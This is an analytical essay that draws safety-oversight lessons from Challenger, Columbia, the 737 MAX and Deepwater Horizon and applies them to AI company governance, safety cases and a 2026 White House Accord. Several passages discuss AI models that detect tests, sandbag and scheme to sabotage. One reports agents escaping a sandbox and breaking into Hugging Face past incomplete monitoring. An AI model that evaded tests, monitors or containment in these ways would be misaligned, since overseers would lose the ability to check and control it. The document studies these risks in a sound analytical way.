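In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA's managers had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Each time an O-ring was damaged and the Shuttle returned safely, engineers and managers following official procedures came to accept more damage. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept a known departure from safety standards because it has not yet led to disaster. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the Rogers Commission, compared the same reasoning to Russian roulette.

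Some engineers never accepted the seal damage. Thiokol's Roger Boisjoly warned in July 1985 that the company might lose a flight, and in October his colleague Robert Ebeling opened a report with "HELP!" But Boisjoly had been comfortable with flying in warmer weather. Ebeling thought Thiokol should stop shipping motors, and admitted that he hadn't told the right people. Vaughan's theory explains the years of flying with damaged seals well, but it explains the teleconference less well, because the engineers there recognised the danger and their managers overruled them.

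NASA lost a second Shuttle, Columbia, and another crew of seven on 1 February 2003. Foam from the fuel tank had punched a hole in the left wing during launch, and the Shuttle broke up while returning to Earth sixteen days later. Foam had come off on earlier flights, and NASA had got used to it. During the mission, engineers estimated the damage with a computer tool meant for debris about 400 times smaller. Some of them raised concerns in e-mails that never reached the managers in charge of the flight.

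The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traced much of the failure of NASA's safety oversight to reforms that the agency had only half carried out. The Rogers Commission had asked for a safety office with direct authority across the agency, its own staff and independence from the programmes. NASA created the office but gave its head no direct authority, and safety staff at the field centres still got most of their money from the programmes they oversaw. Congress's auditors pointed this out in 1990, and a review team warned in 1999 that safety staff were not independent enough. John Logsdon, a member of the board, told PBS that NASA had also cut the Shuttle's budget and workforce by 40 per cent each during the 1990s.

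NASA officials disliked the comparison with Challenger. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Investigators find ‘echoes’ of previous shuttle disaster*, they said that even junior employees could now halt a launch by raising a concern in a pre-flight review. This didn't help engineers worried about a Shuttle already in orbit. There is a better reason to be cautious about the comparison. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) notes that Vaughan wrote most of the chapter comparing the two accidents, so the chapter isn't independent support for her theory. But the findings about money and authority don't depend on the theory.

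The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority as its main remedy. The authority would set the Shuttle's technical requirements, decide what counted as an anomaly, verify that each Shuttle was ready to launch, and be the only body able to grant a waiver. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Under such a system, Mulloy could not have waived his own launch constraint. The Navy's submarine safety programme, which the board had studied, already divided authority in a similar way.

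NASA set up a version of this authority and later moved it to engineers at its field centres. The Shuttle then flew 22 times without another loss before it retired in 2011. But even at the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was about two in three, so we can infer little from this record about whether the reform worked.

### The 737 MAX and delegated certification

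Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down until the pilots lost control. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the plane handled, and the company wanted it to fly enough like older 737s that pilots wouldn't need simulator training.

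The FAA had to certify the design, but under delegated certification it let engineers whom Boeing chose, paid and promoted approve much of it on the agency's behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in this system, while the FAA office overseeing them had about 45 staff, roughly two dozen of them engineers. That is about 60 delegates for each government engineer, though many delegates did this work only part-time. The FAA also delegated more as the project went on, from 28 of 87 certification plans initially to 79 of 91 by November 2016.

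MCAS became much more powerful during development.

| | Early design | Design that went into service |
|---|---|---|
| When it acted | Steep manoeuvres at high speed | At low speed as well |
| What triggered it | A high nose angle and high acceleration together | A high angle reading from one sensor |
| Movement of the tail each time | Up to 0.6 degrees | Up to 2.5 degrees |

Boeing approved the stronger version of MCAS in March 2016. That month, its chief technical pilot asked the FAA to leave the system out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that FAA flight-test staff had known about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training said they had not. The FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS until after the first crash. Boeing had also argued that the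 system's good record on a military tanker was evidence enough, according to Kroll and colleagues, although the tanker's version compared readings from two sensors.

The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2020) pointed out that every MAX had two of these sensors and that relying on one broke an FAA requirement. It also accused Boeing of concealing information. Business Jet Traveler reported that one of Boeing's delegates had asked internally in 2016 about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor readings but didn't tell the FAA. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would react to such a fault within four seconds, but a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten in a company simulator test in 2012. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 per cent of the delegates who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

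The Democratic majority of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee wrote the report, and the committee also blamed "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" when announcing it. In January 2020, an expert panel appointed by the Transportation Department had judged that delegation was basically sound and that certifying the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would not necessarily have made it safer. The panel may be right that delegation can work, but these delegates had weak independence from Boeing, and the FAA had too few engineers to notice what they left out.

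After the first crash, the FAA had better information but still didn't ground the 737 MAX. The agency estimated in December 2018 that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It reminded pilots how to respond and let the MAX fly while Boeing rewrote the software. The Ethiopian crash came three months after that estimate. By then the FAA was failing to use its authority, a problem that more engineers might not have fixed.

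Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve each new delegate individually and give delegates an adviser at the agency. Managers who pressure delegates can be fined. Manufacturers must disclose systems that can change an aircraft's path without a pilot's command. The FAA can't delegate the certification of certain novel features until it has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will behave.

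In February 2024, a legally required expert review reported that Boeing's delegates had become more independent, but that managers still had opportunities to retaliate against them. In May 2025, the FAA renewed Boeing's delegation for three years. That September, it let Boeing resume issuing final airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors. The FAA had stopped Boeing from issuing them in 2019 for the MAX and in 2022 for the 787.

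### Deepwater Horizon and the Minerals Management Service

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst out of a well that the rig Deepwater Horizon was finishing for BP in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded, killing eleven workers. Oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. The regulator, the US Interior Department's Minerals Management Service, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them, and was also responsible for making them drill safely. A presidential commission concluded in January 2011 that raising revenue had become the agency's dominant objective.

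The Minerals Management Service had about 55 inspectors for roughly 3,000 offshore facilities in the Gulf of Mexico, compared with five for 23 on the Pacific coast. An Interior Department review in September 2010 found no formal programme for training and certifying inspectors, who mostly learned from colleagues. Almost half of the inspectors surveyed said their training was insufficient, and some relied on company staff to explain the equipment they were inspecting.

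More inspectors might well have missed the most important mistake. Hours before the explosion, the crew tested whether the cement at the bottom of the well was holding. The pressure readings indicated that it wasn't, but the crew convinced themselves that the readings had a harmless explanation. Federal rules didn't require this test or say how to interpret it. Four days before the explosion, the service had received BP's plan for closing off the well and approved it the same day. The service needed more inspectors, but it also needed engineers who could question that plan and write a standard for the test.

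The service had considered since 1991 whether to require companies to run formal safety management systems, but after industry resistance it left them voluntary until the disaster. The commission reported that between 2004 and 2009, offshore workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies operated in both. Most such deaths come from everyday accidents such as falls, so the figures don't measure the risk of a blowout. But they suggest that something about American practice, perhaps including its regulation, was worse.

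The Minerals Management Service is a standard example of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. A month after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon explosion, the Interior Department's inspector general reported that staff at the agency's office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, had accepted gifts such as sports tickets from oil companies. One inspector had visited a company's platforms four times while negotiating for a job with that company. But the Lake Charles office didn't oversee BP's well, and much of the gift-taking was several years old. Dependence on industry expertise probably mattered more than bribery. The government also wanted revenue and domestic oil, which pushed the regulator to favor the industry, so keeping company money out of the agency would not have removed the conflict of interest.

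By October 2011 the Interior Department had replaced the Minerals Management Service with separate bodies for revenue, leasing and safety, so that the safety regulator was no longer also responsible for collecting oil revenue. Congress had broken up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 for a similar reason, because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Separation made the offshore safety regulator more independent but didn't give it expertise, and the new bureau had to compete with oil companies for engineers. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office reported that the bureau's reorganisation had still not corrected long-standing weaknesses in investigation and enforcement.

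### Are AI companies drifting the same way?

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) use Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX to describe four mechanisms by which competent, well-meaning organisations drift towards disaster. They argue that each mechanism has a counterpart in AI.

| Mechanism | Example from an earlier disaster | Counterpart at AI companies |
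|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Thiokol's engineers had to prove that Challenger was unsafe | Competition between companies, and between the US and China, makes those who want a delay justify it |
| False assurance from past success | Each safe flight with a damaged seal made the next easier to approve | Good test scores and earlier releases without catastrophe count as evidence that the next model is safe |
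| Structural secrecy, in which hierarchy and division of labour keep information from decision-makers | At Three Mile Island, knowledge of earlier trouble didn't reach people who could act on it | Safety researchers' findings may not reach, or bind, those who decide on a release |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing's employees did much of the FAA's checking | Companies write, apply and enforce their own safety policies, and outsiders fall behind on expertise |

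Their direct evidence about AI is thin. They cite the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and the resignations of safety researchers who said that products had taken priority over safety. They concede that the resignations and the companies' revisions of safety policies are consistent with normalisation, but also with organisations learning under difficult conditions.

The larger weakness is the choice of cases. Barkett and colleagues picked disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they accept that such cases show how drift works, not how often it ends in failure. NASA's managers made a similar mistake when they looked only at flights with damaged seals. Testing whether the four mechanisms predict disaster would also require studying organisations that had them and stayed safe. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies, which found evidence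 of normalised deviance in every industry examined, including aviation and nuclear power. If it is that common, finding it at an AI company is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

Deepwater Horizon, which Barkett and colleagues didn't use, is a partial check on the list. The well was about six weeks behind schedule. Executives were on the rig the day of the blowout, partly to praise its seven years without a serious injury. Transocean, which owned the rig, had narrowly avoided a similar blowout in the North Sea four months earlier, but the lesson had not reached the crew. The regulator was also weak, so all four mechanisms were present. The list therefore describes a fourth disaster well, but it still hasn't been compared with cases that didn't end in disaster.

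Delegation illustrates what that comparison might show. The FAA has relied on private designees for decades, during which American air travel became extremely safe. When the House report came out, the agency replied that its processes "have consistently produced safe aircraft designs", according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. Past success like this is evidence when there is enough of it and conditions stay the same, so Barkett and colleagues go too far in calling arguments from it logically invalid. Millions of airline flights are a lot of evidence. Challenger's managers had only 24 safe Shuttle flights, and a run that long has about a 44 per cent chance of happening even if one flight in thirty ends in disaster. None of those flights had launched in temperatures nearly as cold. AI companies are closer to NASA's position, since each new model differs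 from the last and may do things its predecessors couldn't.

Normalisation of deviance also explains the 737 MAX less well than it explains Challenger. The theory does not require dishonesty, but in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted the only pilot charged. If concealment was part of the problem, then disclosure duties and penalties matter as well as culture. "Erosion" is an odd word for most oversight of AI companies, because the FAA delegated authority to Boeing and could take it back, whereas AI companies mostly started checking themselves before any regulator was responsible for checking them.

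Even so, the cases support much of what Barkett and colleagues recommend. They want safety staff to be able to halt a release, and the managers responsible for shipping it to have no power to overrule them. They also want companies to answer safety objections in writing, show evidence of safety before each wider release, and use outside testers who don't depend on them for access or money. NASA's experience between 1986 and 2003 is a warning about relying on internal safety staff, because a safety office can look independent on an organisation chart while its staff are paid by the programme they check.

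Barkett and colleagues also propose testing their theory by tracking how companies revise their safety policies. Revisions should follow new safety evidence if companies are learning, and should loosen the policies after competitors' moves if companies are normalising risk. The test is fair because it could prove them wrong, but a rival's release and a new safety finding may arrive in the same month, making it hard to tell which prompted a revision. Published policies also leave out the exceptions that managers grant in private. Challenger's six waivers didn't appear even in NASA's flight readiness briefings, so an outsider reading only the official rules would have thought that the launch constraint was still stopping flights.

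## Which lessons from these industries apply to AI, and which do not?

Lessons about who should check whom mostly apply to AI. Lessons about how to check apply less well, because they usually depend on engineers being able to state in advance what a system should do and then test whether it does. Engineers can specify how quickly a valve must close, for example, but nobody can specify what a general-purpose AI model should do in every situation its users might put it in.

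### Where AI breaks the usual method

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) divide the work of making a critical system safe into eight steps. Both are computer scientists with decades of experience in safety-critical software.

| Step | What it could involve for an autopilot |
|---|---|
| 1. Describe the environment | The aircraft, the weather, the sensors and the crew |
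| 2. State what the system must do | Hold the altitude within a set range |
| 3. Look for hazards | The nose could pitch down without a command |
| 4. Set safety requirements | No single fault may cause a catastrophe |
| 5. Check that the requirements cover every hazard | Ask what happens if a sensor gives a false reading |
| 6. Specify how the system will work | Say how the software turns readings into commands |
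| 7. Verify that the finished system complies | Review and test the code |
| 8. Argue that all this is enough | Present the evidence to the regulator |

Steps 6 and 7 are hard to carry out for any machine learning system, because nobody specifies or fully understands what training produces. Steps 1 to 5 are hard for general-purpose models in particular, because developers release them without knowing what people will use them for.

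The unknown uses may be the bigger problem. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure at step 7, even though the industry mostly relies on ordinary code reviews and tests. They trace the accidents to step 5 and the steps that feed into it. On the 737 MAX, for example, Boeing's requirements didn't deal properly with a faulty sensor.

The FAA approves software only as part of an aircraft, engine or propeller that it certifies, because the same code could be safe in one aircraft and deadly in another. Under the same approach, a company selling AI software to hospitals would do the first five steps for its own product, and the model's developer would supply evidence about the model. This seems sensible for hospitals, but it doesn't cover a criminal who uses the model to write malware, or an agent that breaks into another company's computers during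 a test, because nobody in those cases is selling a product and analysing its hazards.

### Who checks, and what a test can show

The lesson that overseers should be separate from promoters applies to AI, because the reason for it has little to do with reactors or oil wells. A ministry that oversees AI while wanting its country to lead in it has the same conflict of interest as the old Atomic Energy Commission.

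A separate regulator would be harder to staff for AI than it was for nuclear power. Nuclear power began as a government programme, so in 1974 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could take most of its experts from the agency it replaced. Frontier AI was built by private companies, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that only a handful of well-resourced organisations can evaluate it rigorously from outside. A new regulator would have to recruit many of its experts from the companies it oversees.

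An AI model may detect a test and behave differently, a problem for independent verification that the Navy did not have when it inspected welds in pipe joints. A model may also deliberately do badly in a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging.

Suppose that a new model has a 10 per cent chance of being one that would sabotage its owner's work, and that a harmless model always passes the safety tests. If a saboteur would pass only 5 per cent of the time, a pass reduces the chance that the model is a saboteur to about 0.6 per cent. If a saboteur would pass 80 per cent of the time because it usually spots the tests, the chance falls only to about 8 per cent. A second tester with similar tests would add little, because the model would probably spot those too.

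Bloomfield and Rushby think that testing a model from outside, without understanding how it works, gives "very low confidence". Ziosi and colleagues cite studies in which testers who saw only a model's outputs missed risks, and suggest that reliable conclusions may require access to its training data and inner workings.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend adding a guard, a separate and simpler component that monitors the system as it runs and blocks dangerous actions. A nuclear plant's protection system needs to measure only a few things, such as temperature, pressure and flow, and it shuts the reactor down if they leave a safe range. A guard on an AI agent could block payments above a limit or connections to unapproved computers. Guards work when a bad action is easy to recognise, so one would help much less with an agent that writes thousands of lines of code containing one subtle flaw.

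### Reports, licences and checklists

Incident reporting should work for AI once companies know what to report. A pilot can usually recognise a near miss. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) points out that harms from AI often lack such clear boundaries, because a cyberattack may turn into a biosafety problem, or psychological harm may build up slowly among vulnerable users. One answer is to decide in advance which events to report, a recommendation Hatz (2025) found in reviewing 43 works for *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. A company that keeps full records can also rerun the same model in the same situation thousands of times and measure how often the model fails, which the investigators of TWA Flight 514 could not do.

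Licensing before operation needs more adjustment to suit AI. In Britain nobody may install or operate certain nuclear facilities without a licence, as the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* explain. An AI licence would have to cover testing and internal use as well as public release, and a licence for one version of a model would be out of date within months. Licensing the developer would make more sense, with conditions on how it tests, secures and changes its models. British nuclear licences already work similarly, with 36 standard conditions that apply for as long as the operator holds the site.

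A regulator that withdraws a licence must also be able to stop the system. If a company runs a model only on its own computers, it can cut off every customer at once, which is faster than grounding a fleet of aircraft. But if the company publishes the model's weights, anyone with a copy can keep using the model, so nearly all of a regulator's power over it comes before release. Hatz notes that even researchers who want governments to control AI chips as they control uranium accept that released weights have no direct nuclear parallel.

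Checklists have a narrower use. Kroll and colleagues quote the aviation saying that checklists are "written in blood", meaning that people often adopt and follow them only after a disaster. AI has had few disasters to learn from. Staff can still use a checklist to confirm that they tested the version they are about to release, or that logging is on, but not to find out whether the model is hiding something.

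### Borrowing a number

Older industries often have defined limits on acceptable risk. Ziosi and colleagues give two examples. In American aviation, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. For British nuclear plants, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those limits, the operator must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), the point at which further measures would cost grossly more than they were worth.

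These numbers depend on a method for estimating rare accidents. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) traces it to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which broke accidents down into smaller events and estimated how likely each one was. For example, if a plant loses outside power once in ten years, its backup generators all fail in one of every thousand such cases, and engineers then fail to restore power in time in one case out of ten, multiplying these gives one accident in 100,000 years. Engineers can check the estimate without waiting for an accident, because power cuts and generator failures are common enough to count.

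The method works poorly for frontier AI because nobody can list all the ways a model might fail, and there are no past cases to count for the worst outcomes, such as humans losing control of AI systems. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) observe in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that if human extinction is treated as infinitely severe, even a tiny chance of it makes the total risk infinite. They suggest reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) as a way round this, but applying ALARP also requires a finite estimate of what a reduction in risk is worth.

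Someone also has to decide how much risk the public should bear. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, estimated in 1969 that people accept about a thousand times more risk from activities they choose than from ones imposed on them. Bloomfield and Rushby report a judgment that people tolerate about a hundred times fewer deaths from self-driving cars than from human drivers. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that no society has yet agreed on a tolerable risk from AI, so companies that borrow the vocabulary of safety engineering display only a "veneer of safety".

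Most AI companies use capability thresholds instead. For example, a company might promise extra precautions once a model could help a non-expert make a biological weapon. Such a threshold is a reasonable warning sign, but it doesn't specify what probability of an attack, or how many deaths, the company would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer at 7 per cent for setting a risk tolerance, because the developer's policy never explicitly stated one.

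Some companies also consider only whether a new model adds much risk compared with an earlier model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can then rise without anyone noticing. If each model is 10 per cent riskier than the last, an increase that may seem acceptable each time, the tenth successor is about 2.6 times as risky as the original.

Numerical risk estimates may still be useful for some kinds of misuse. Ziosi and colleagues describe nine models that estimate the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks, and criminals have carried out enough attacks without AI to provide a baseline. For loss of control, a precise figure would mostly be expert guesswork.

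### Safety cases as a test of transfer

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice grew out of British nuclear regulation. A 1957 reactor fire at Windscale, in north-west England, led to Britain's first Nuclear Installations Act and a nuclear inspectorate, according to NEI Magazine's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. Feakins and colleagues date the industry's formal introduction of safety cases to 1965. Today operators must produce safety cases and review them periodically, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation has detailed guidance for the inspectors who judge them.

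A safety case starts with a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. For example, Bloomfield and Rushby answer the fear that a power reactor could explode like an atomic bomb by pointing out that its core doesn't contain enough fissile material. They consider this argument much stronger than showing that a core with enough material would probably not explode.

For AI, a developer could argue that a model is unable to do serious harm, that safeguards would stop it if it tried, or that it wouldn't try. Google DeepMind published a safety case of the first kind for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model. The argument runs roughly as follows:

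1. To cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, a model needs to be as stealthy as the stealthiest humans. It also needs situational awareness, meaning some understanding of what it is and how people are using and monitoring it.
2. Tests show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. Therefore it can't cause severe harm in this way.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for flaws in that case that took about four person-months. The reviewers praised Google DeepMind for publishing a clear argument and its tests, but found that the case didn't define "severe harm", so they had to choose their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion. The case also didn't specify whether the "model" included tools and long-term memory. It covered "internal deployment", which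 could mean use by a small research team or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It gave no conditions under which it would expire, although the company was working to improve some of the abilities the argument relied on the model lacking.

The reviewers also disputed the first premise. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, costing an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million in 45 minutes because of a bad software release. Neither incident required stealth. Knight's loss falls below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, and both incidents were accidents, whereas Google DeepMind was writing about deliberate harm. Still, the CrowdStrike incident makes the premise hard to defend, because a single malicious update could probably do as much damage as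 that careless one.

The second premise assumes that the model tried its best in the tests. A model that was good at hiding its abilities might fail a stealth test on purpose, so failure is weaker evidence of inability than it looks. Barrett and colleagues thought the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini did poorly on these particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use.

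Google DeepMind may have meant the document as research, and the reviewers couldn't tell whether it had played any part in the decision to deploy the model. Bloomfield was one of the reviewers, so the review isn't independent support for his paper with Rushby. But other safety specialists have noticed similar gaps. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reports that reviewers were surprised when an AI safety case didn't begin by listing hazards, as is normal in other industries. An author who skips this step can easily write a good argument about one danger and overlook the rest.

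Feakins and colleagues object that most AI safety cases start too late. Engineers make an airliner safe through careful choices from the first drawings onwards, not just by testing it, and they keep updating its safety case until it is retired. An AI developer would likewise have to explain how it chose its training data and methods, and what it will do when the model changes.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that companies should write safety cases at all. He thinks that having to argue for safety makes people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risks throughout development. That answers the complaint about poor safety cases, but even a good one gives its author a reason to prefer reassuring evidence. Ziosi and colleagues also argue that safety cases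 were designed for mature technology and can't rule out risks that nobody has thought of.

The Google DeepMind review suggests that safety cases can help critics find flaws in a developer's reasoning, even though they can't yet give much assurance that a frontier model is safe. Because the company had published its reasoning, six outsiders working one day a week could find a premise that didn't hold up. They would have had much less to examine if it had published only test scores. Anthropic and Google DeepMind already include safety cases in their safety policies.

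### Does borrowing do more harm than good?

Kroll and colleagues make a strong case for applying these industries' lessons to AI. They describe AI systems as "not so novel nor resistant to assessment", because disasters often come from rushed work, bad incentives and managers who don't want to hear bad news. The Shuttle fits this argument well, since better communication would have helped whether the weak part was a rubber seal or a neural network. Fukushima fits too, as *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that Japan's nuclear governance encouraged people to overlook uncomfortable knowledge while following formal procedures.

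Kroll and colleagues exclude risks from hypothetical future AI, so their argument applies better to a hospital's biased software than to a model that can deceive its testers. Organisational reform is necessary to manage a model like that, but probably not sufficient.

Sceptics worry that borrowed practices will become rituals. Airlines understand aircraft well enough to know which precautions matter, and can rehearse emergencies in simulators. An AI company that copies an expensive procedure may be unable to tell whether it works. Staff then find that nothing bad happens when they skip it, and skipping it becomes normal, a pattern known as normalisation of deviance. High-reliability principles such as preoccupation with failure could also become rituals.

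Safety practices can become rituals even when the technology is familiar. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer had recently completed a safety case, which an official review later found to be full of errors. Many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because the type had flown for about thirty years. The Office for Nuclear Regulation later added the review's lessons to its guidance on inspecting safety cases. Immature science isn't the only cause of ritual, so waiting for better science wouldn't prevent it. An AI company could instead test a borrowed practice by secretly giving a model a known fault and checking whether the practice finds it.

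Hatz's review lists the main objections to comparing AI with nuclear technology: AI is software, which is hard to detect and verify; private companies lead its development; it changes very quickly; and countries don't agree about its dangers as they did about those of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Hatz replies that comparisons can also teach people what won't work. That is a good reason to study nuclear history, but not to copy nuclear institutions.

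Many of these objections concern weapons and proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Kierans and colleagues avoid some of them by comparing AI with civilian nuclear power stations, where the problem is preventing accidents at facilities whose owners are known. But this comparison is also misleading if it implies that AI engineers understand their models as well as nuclear engineers understand a reactor.

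On the evidence so far, the seven lessons sort as follows.

| Lesson | Verdict | Condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Separate promoters from overseers | Holds | The overseer needs a way to recruit experts |
| Report incidents | Holds | Someone must define reportable events first |
| Verify independently | Needs change | Testers need inside access, and guards should limit the damage if they are wrong |
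| License before operation | Needs change | License the developer, starting before internal use |
| Write safety cases | Needs change | Start during development, and invite outsiders to attack the argument |
| Set numerical risk targets | Fails for loss of control | May work for misuse with a good historical record |
| Use checklists | Fails as evidence that a model is safe | Still useful for routine steps |

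## What does an AI company need inside it?

An AI company needs staff who test its models, secure them, watch what they do and stop them when something goes wrong. It also needs internal auditors who check that work, and a board that hears from the auditors directly rather than through the managers who want to ship the product. The largest American developers have most of these in some form. A series of incidents in 2026 exposed gaps, mostly in how the companies controlled unreleased models.

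### Six jobs

| Job | Before release | During release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability and alignment testing | Find out whether the model could do serious harm, and whether it follows instructions honestly | Confirm that customers are getting the version that passed | Retest after updates |
| Information security | Keep thieves away from the weights, and test models away from the internet | Limit what the model and its first users can reach | Look for theft and close new holes |
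| Monitoring | Watch models in training, in tests and in staff use | Watch the first customers closely before adding more | Look for misuse and for agents exceeding their instructions |
| Incident response | Stop a training run or a test | Halt the rollout | Cut off the model, warn anyone affected and find the cause |
| Internal audit | Check that the tests and monitoring really happen | Check who approved the release and any exceptions | Check that somebody fixed the known problems |
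| Board oversight | Hear the checkers' objections | Delay the release if necessary | Review incidents and management's response |

An AI company's information security has to keep thieves from copying a model's weights, because they could then run the model without the developer's safeguards. It also has to contain the model itself, so companies test agents in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment from which the agent shouldn't be able to reach the internet or the company's other systems.

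Internal auditors check a company's safety controls rather than its models. Suppose a company believes it monitors every job in which a model can use software tools, but it misses one in ten. An auditor who picks 50 jobs at random and asks for the monitoring records has a 99.5 per cent chance of finding at least one gap. If the company misses only one in fifty, the chance is still 64 per cent. This check takes little work, provided the auditor can get the records and nobody can alter them. In September 2026 OpenAI recommended storing records of what agents do in a form that staff and agents can't edit, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

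Incident response needs people at all hours. Staffing one post around the clock takes five or six people, as in a nuclear control room, so a company that always wanted a safety specialist, a security specialist and a researcher on duty would need 15 to 18. It could use fewer people if they were on call at home, but they would respond more slowly.

Whoever is on duty should be able to stop a training run without asking a manager, just as any sailor on an aircraft carrier can abort a landing. Stopping a run by mistake usually loses little work, because developers save copies of the model during training and can restart from the latest one. Withdrawing a product that hospitals rely on could itself cause harm, so a company might reasonably leave that decision to someone more senior.

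### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a short agreement about how companies should check their own models. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, although "superintelligence" normally means AI far more capable than any human. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

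Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

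Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the Accord's four layers in full. The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists those dates.

| Layer | What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment in training and in use, and make sure they don't hack into other systems | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
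| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that problems get fixed | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Hear from the teams running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and make sure problems get fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The design sensibly separates the people who run the controls from the people who check them, and lets the checkers report to the board. But the wording is loose enough that a company could meet the December deadline with a team of three who answer to the head of product. Companies are to "empower" the team, but the Accord gives it no explicit right to halt a model. Each company writes its own minimum standards, and the external auditor has no deadline for finishing. The White House statement quoted by Reuters says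 only that the companies "will aim to" hold the board meeting.

A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. The Accord has no legal weight, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Eastland, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, 2026). Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) includes "police yourselves" in its summary of the terms. The four commitments add little to what the leading companies had already promised, according to *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group.

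The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *A ‘Morally Binding’ White House Accord on AI Safety*, was more favourable, calling the accord "nonzero Actual Progress". That seems fair, given that Trump had earlier dismissed fears about AI as a hoax and has now signed a text that leaves open the option of turning its measures into law. The deadlines also help, because from February 2027 anyone can ask a signatory who its auditor is and whether its board committee has met.

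The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which the Center for AI Safety thinks could be the most important part. Competitors who agree to slow down risk breaking antitrust law, and a lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of doing so. Amodei has asked the government for a narrow waiver. An agreement without legal force seems unlikely to provide one, although the president's signature may make federal prosecutors less likely to object.

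### What went wrong in 2026

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, they first escaped from a sandbox that OpenAI had trusted too much. Monitoring should have caught them next, but OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had concentrated on staff use and the largest training runs and did not cover every job in which a model used tools.

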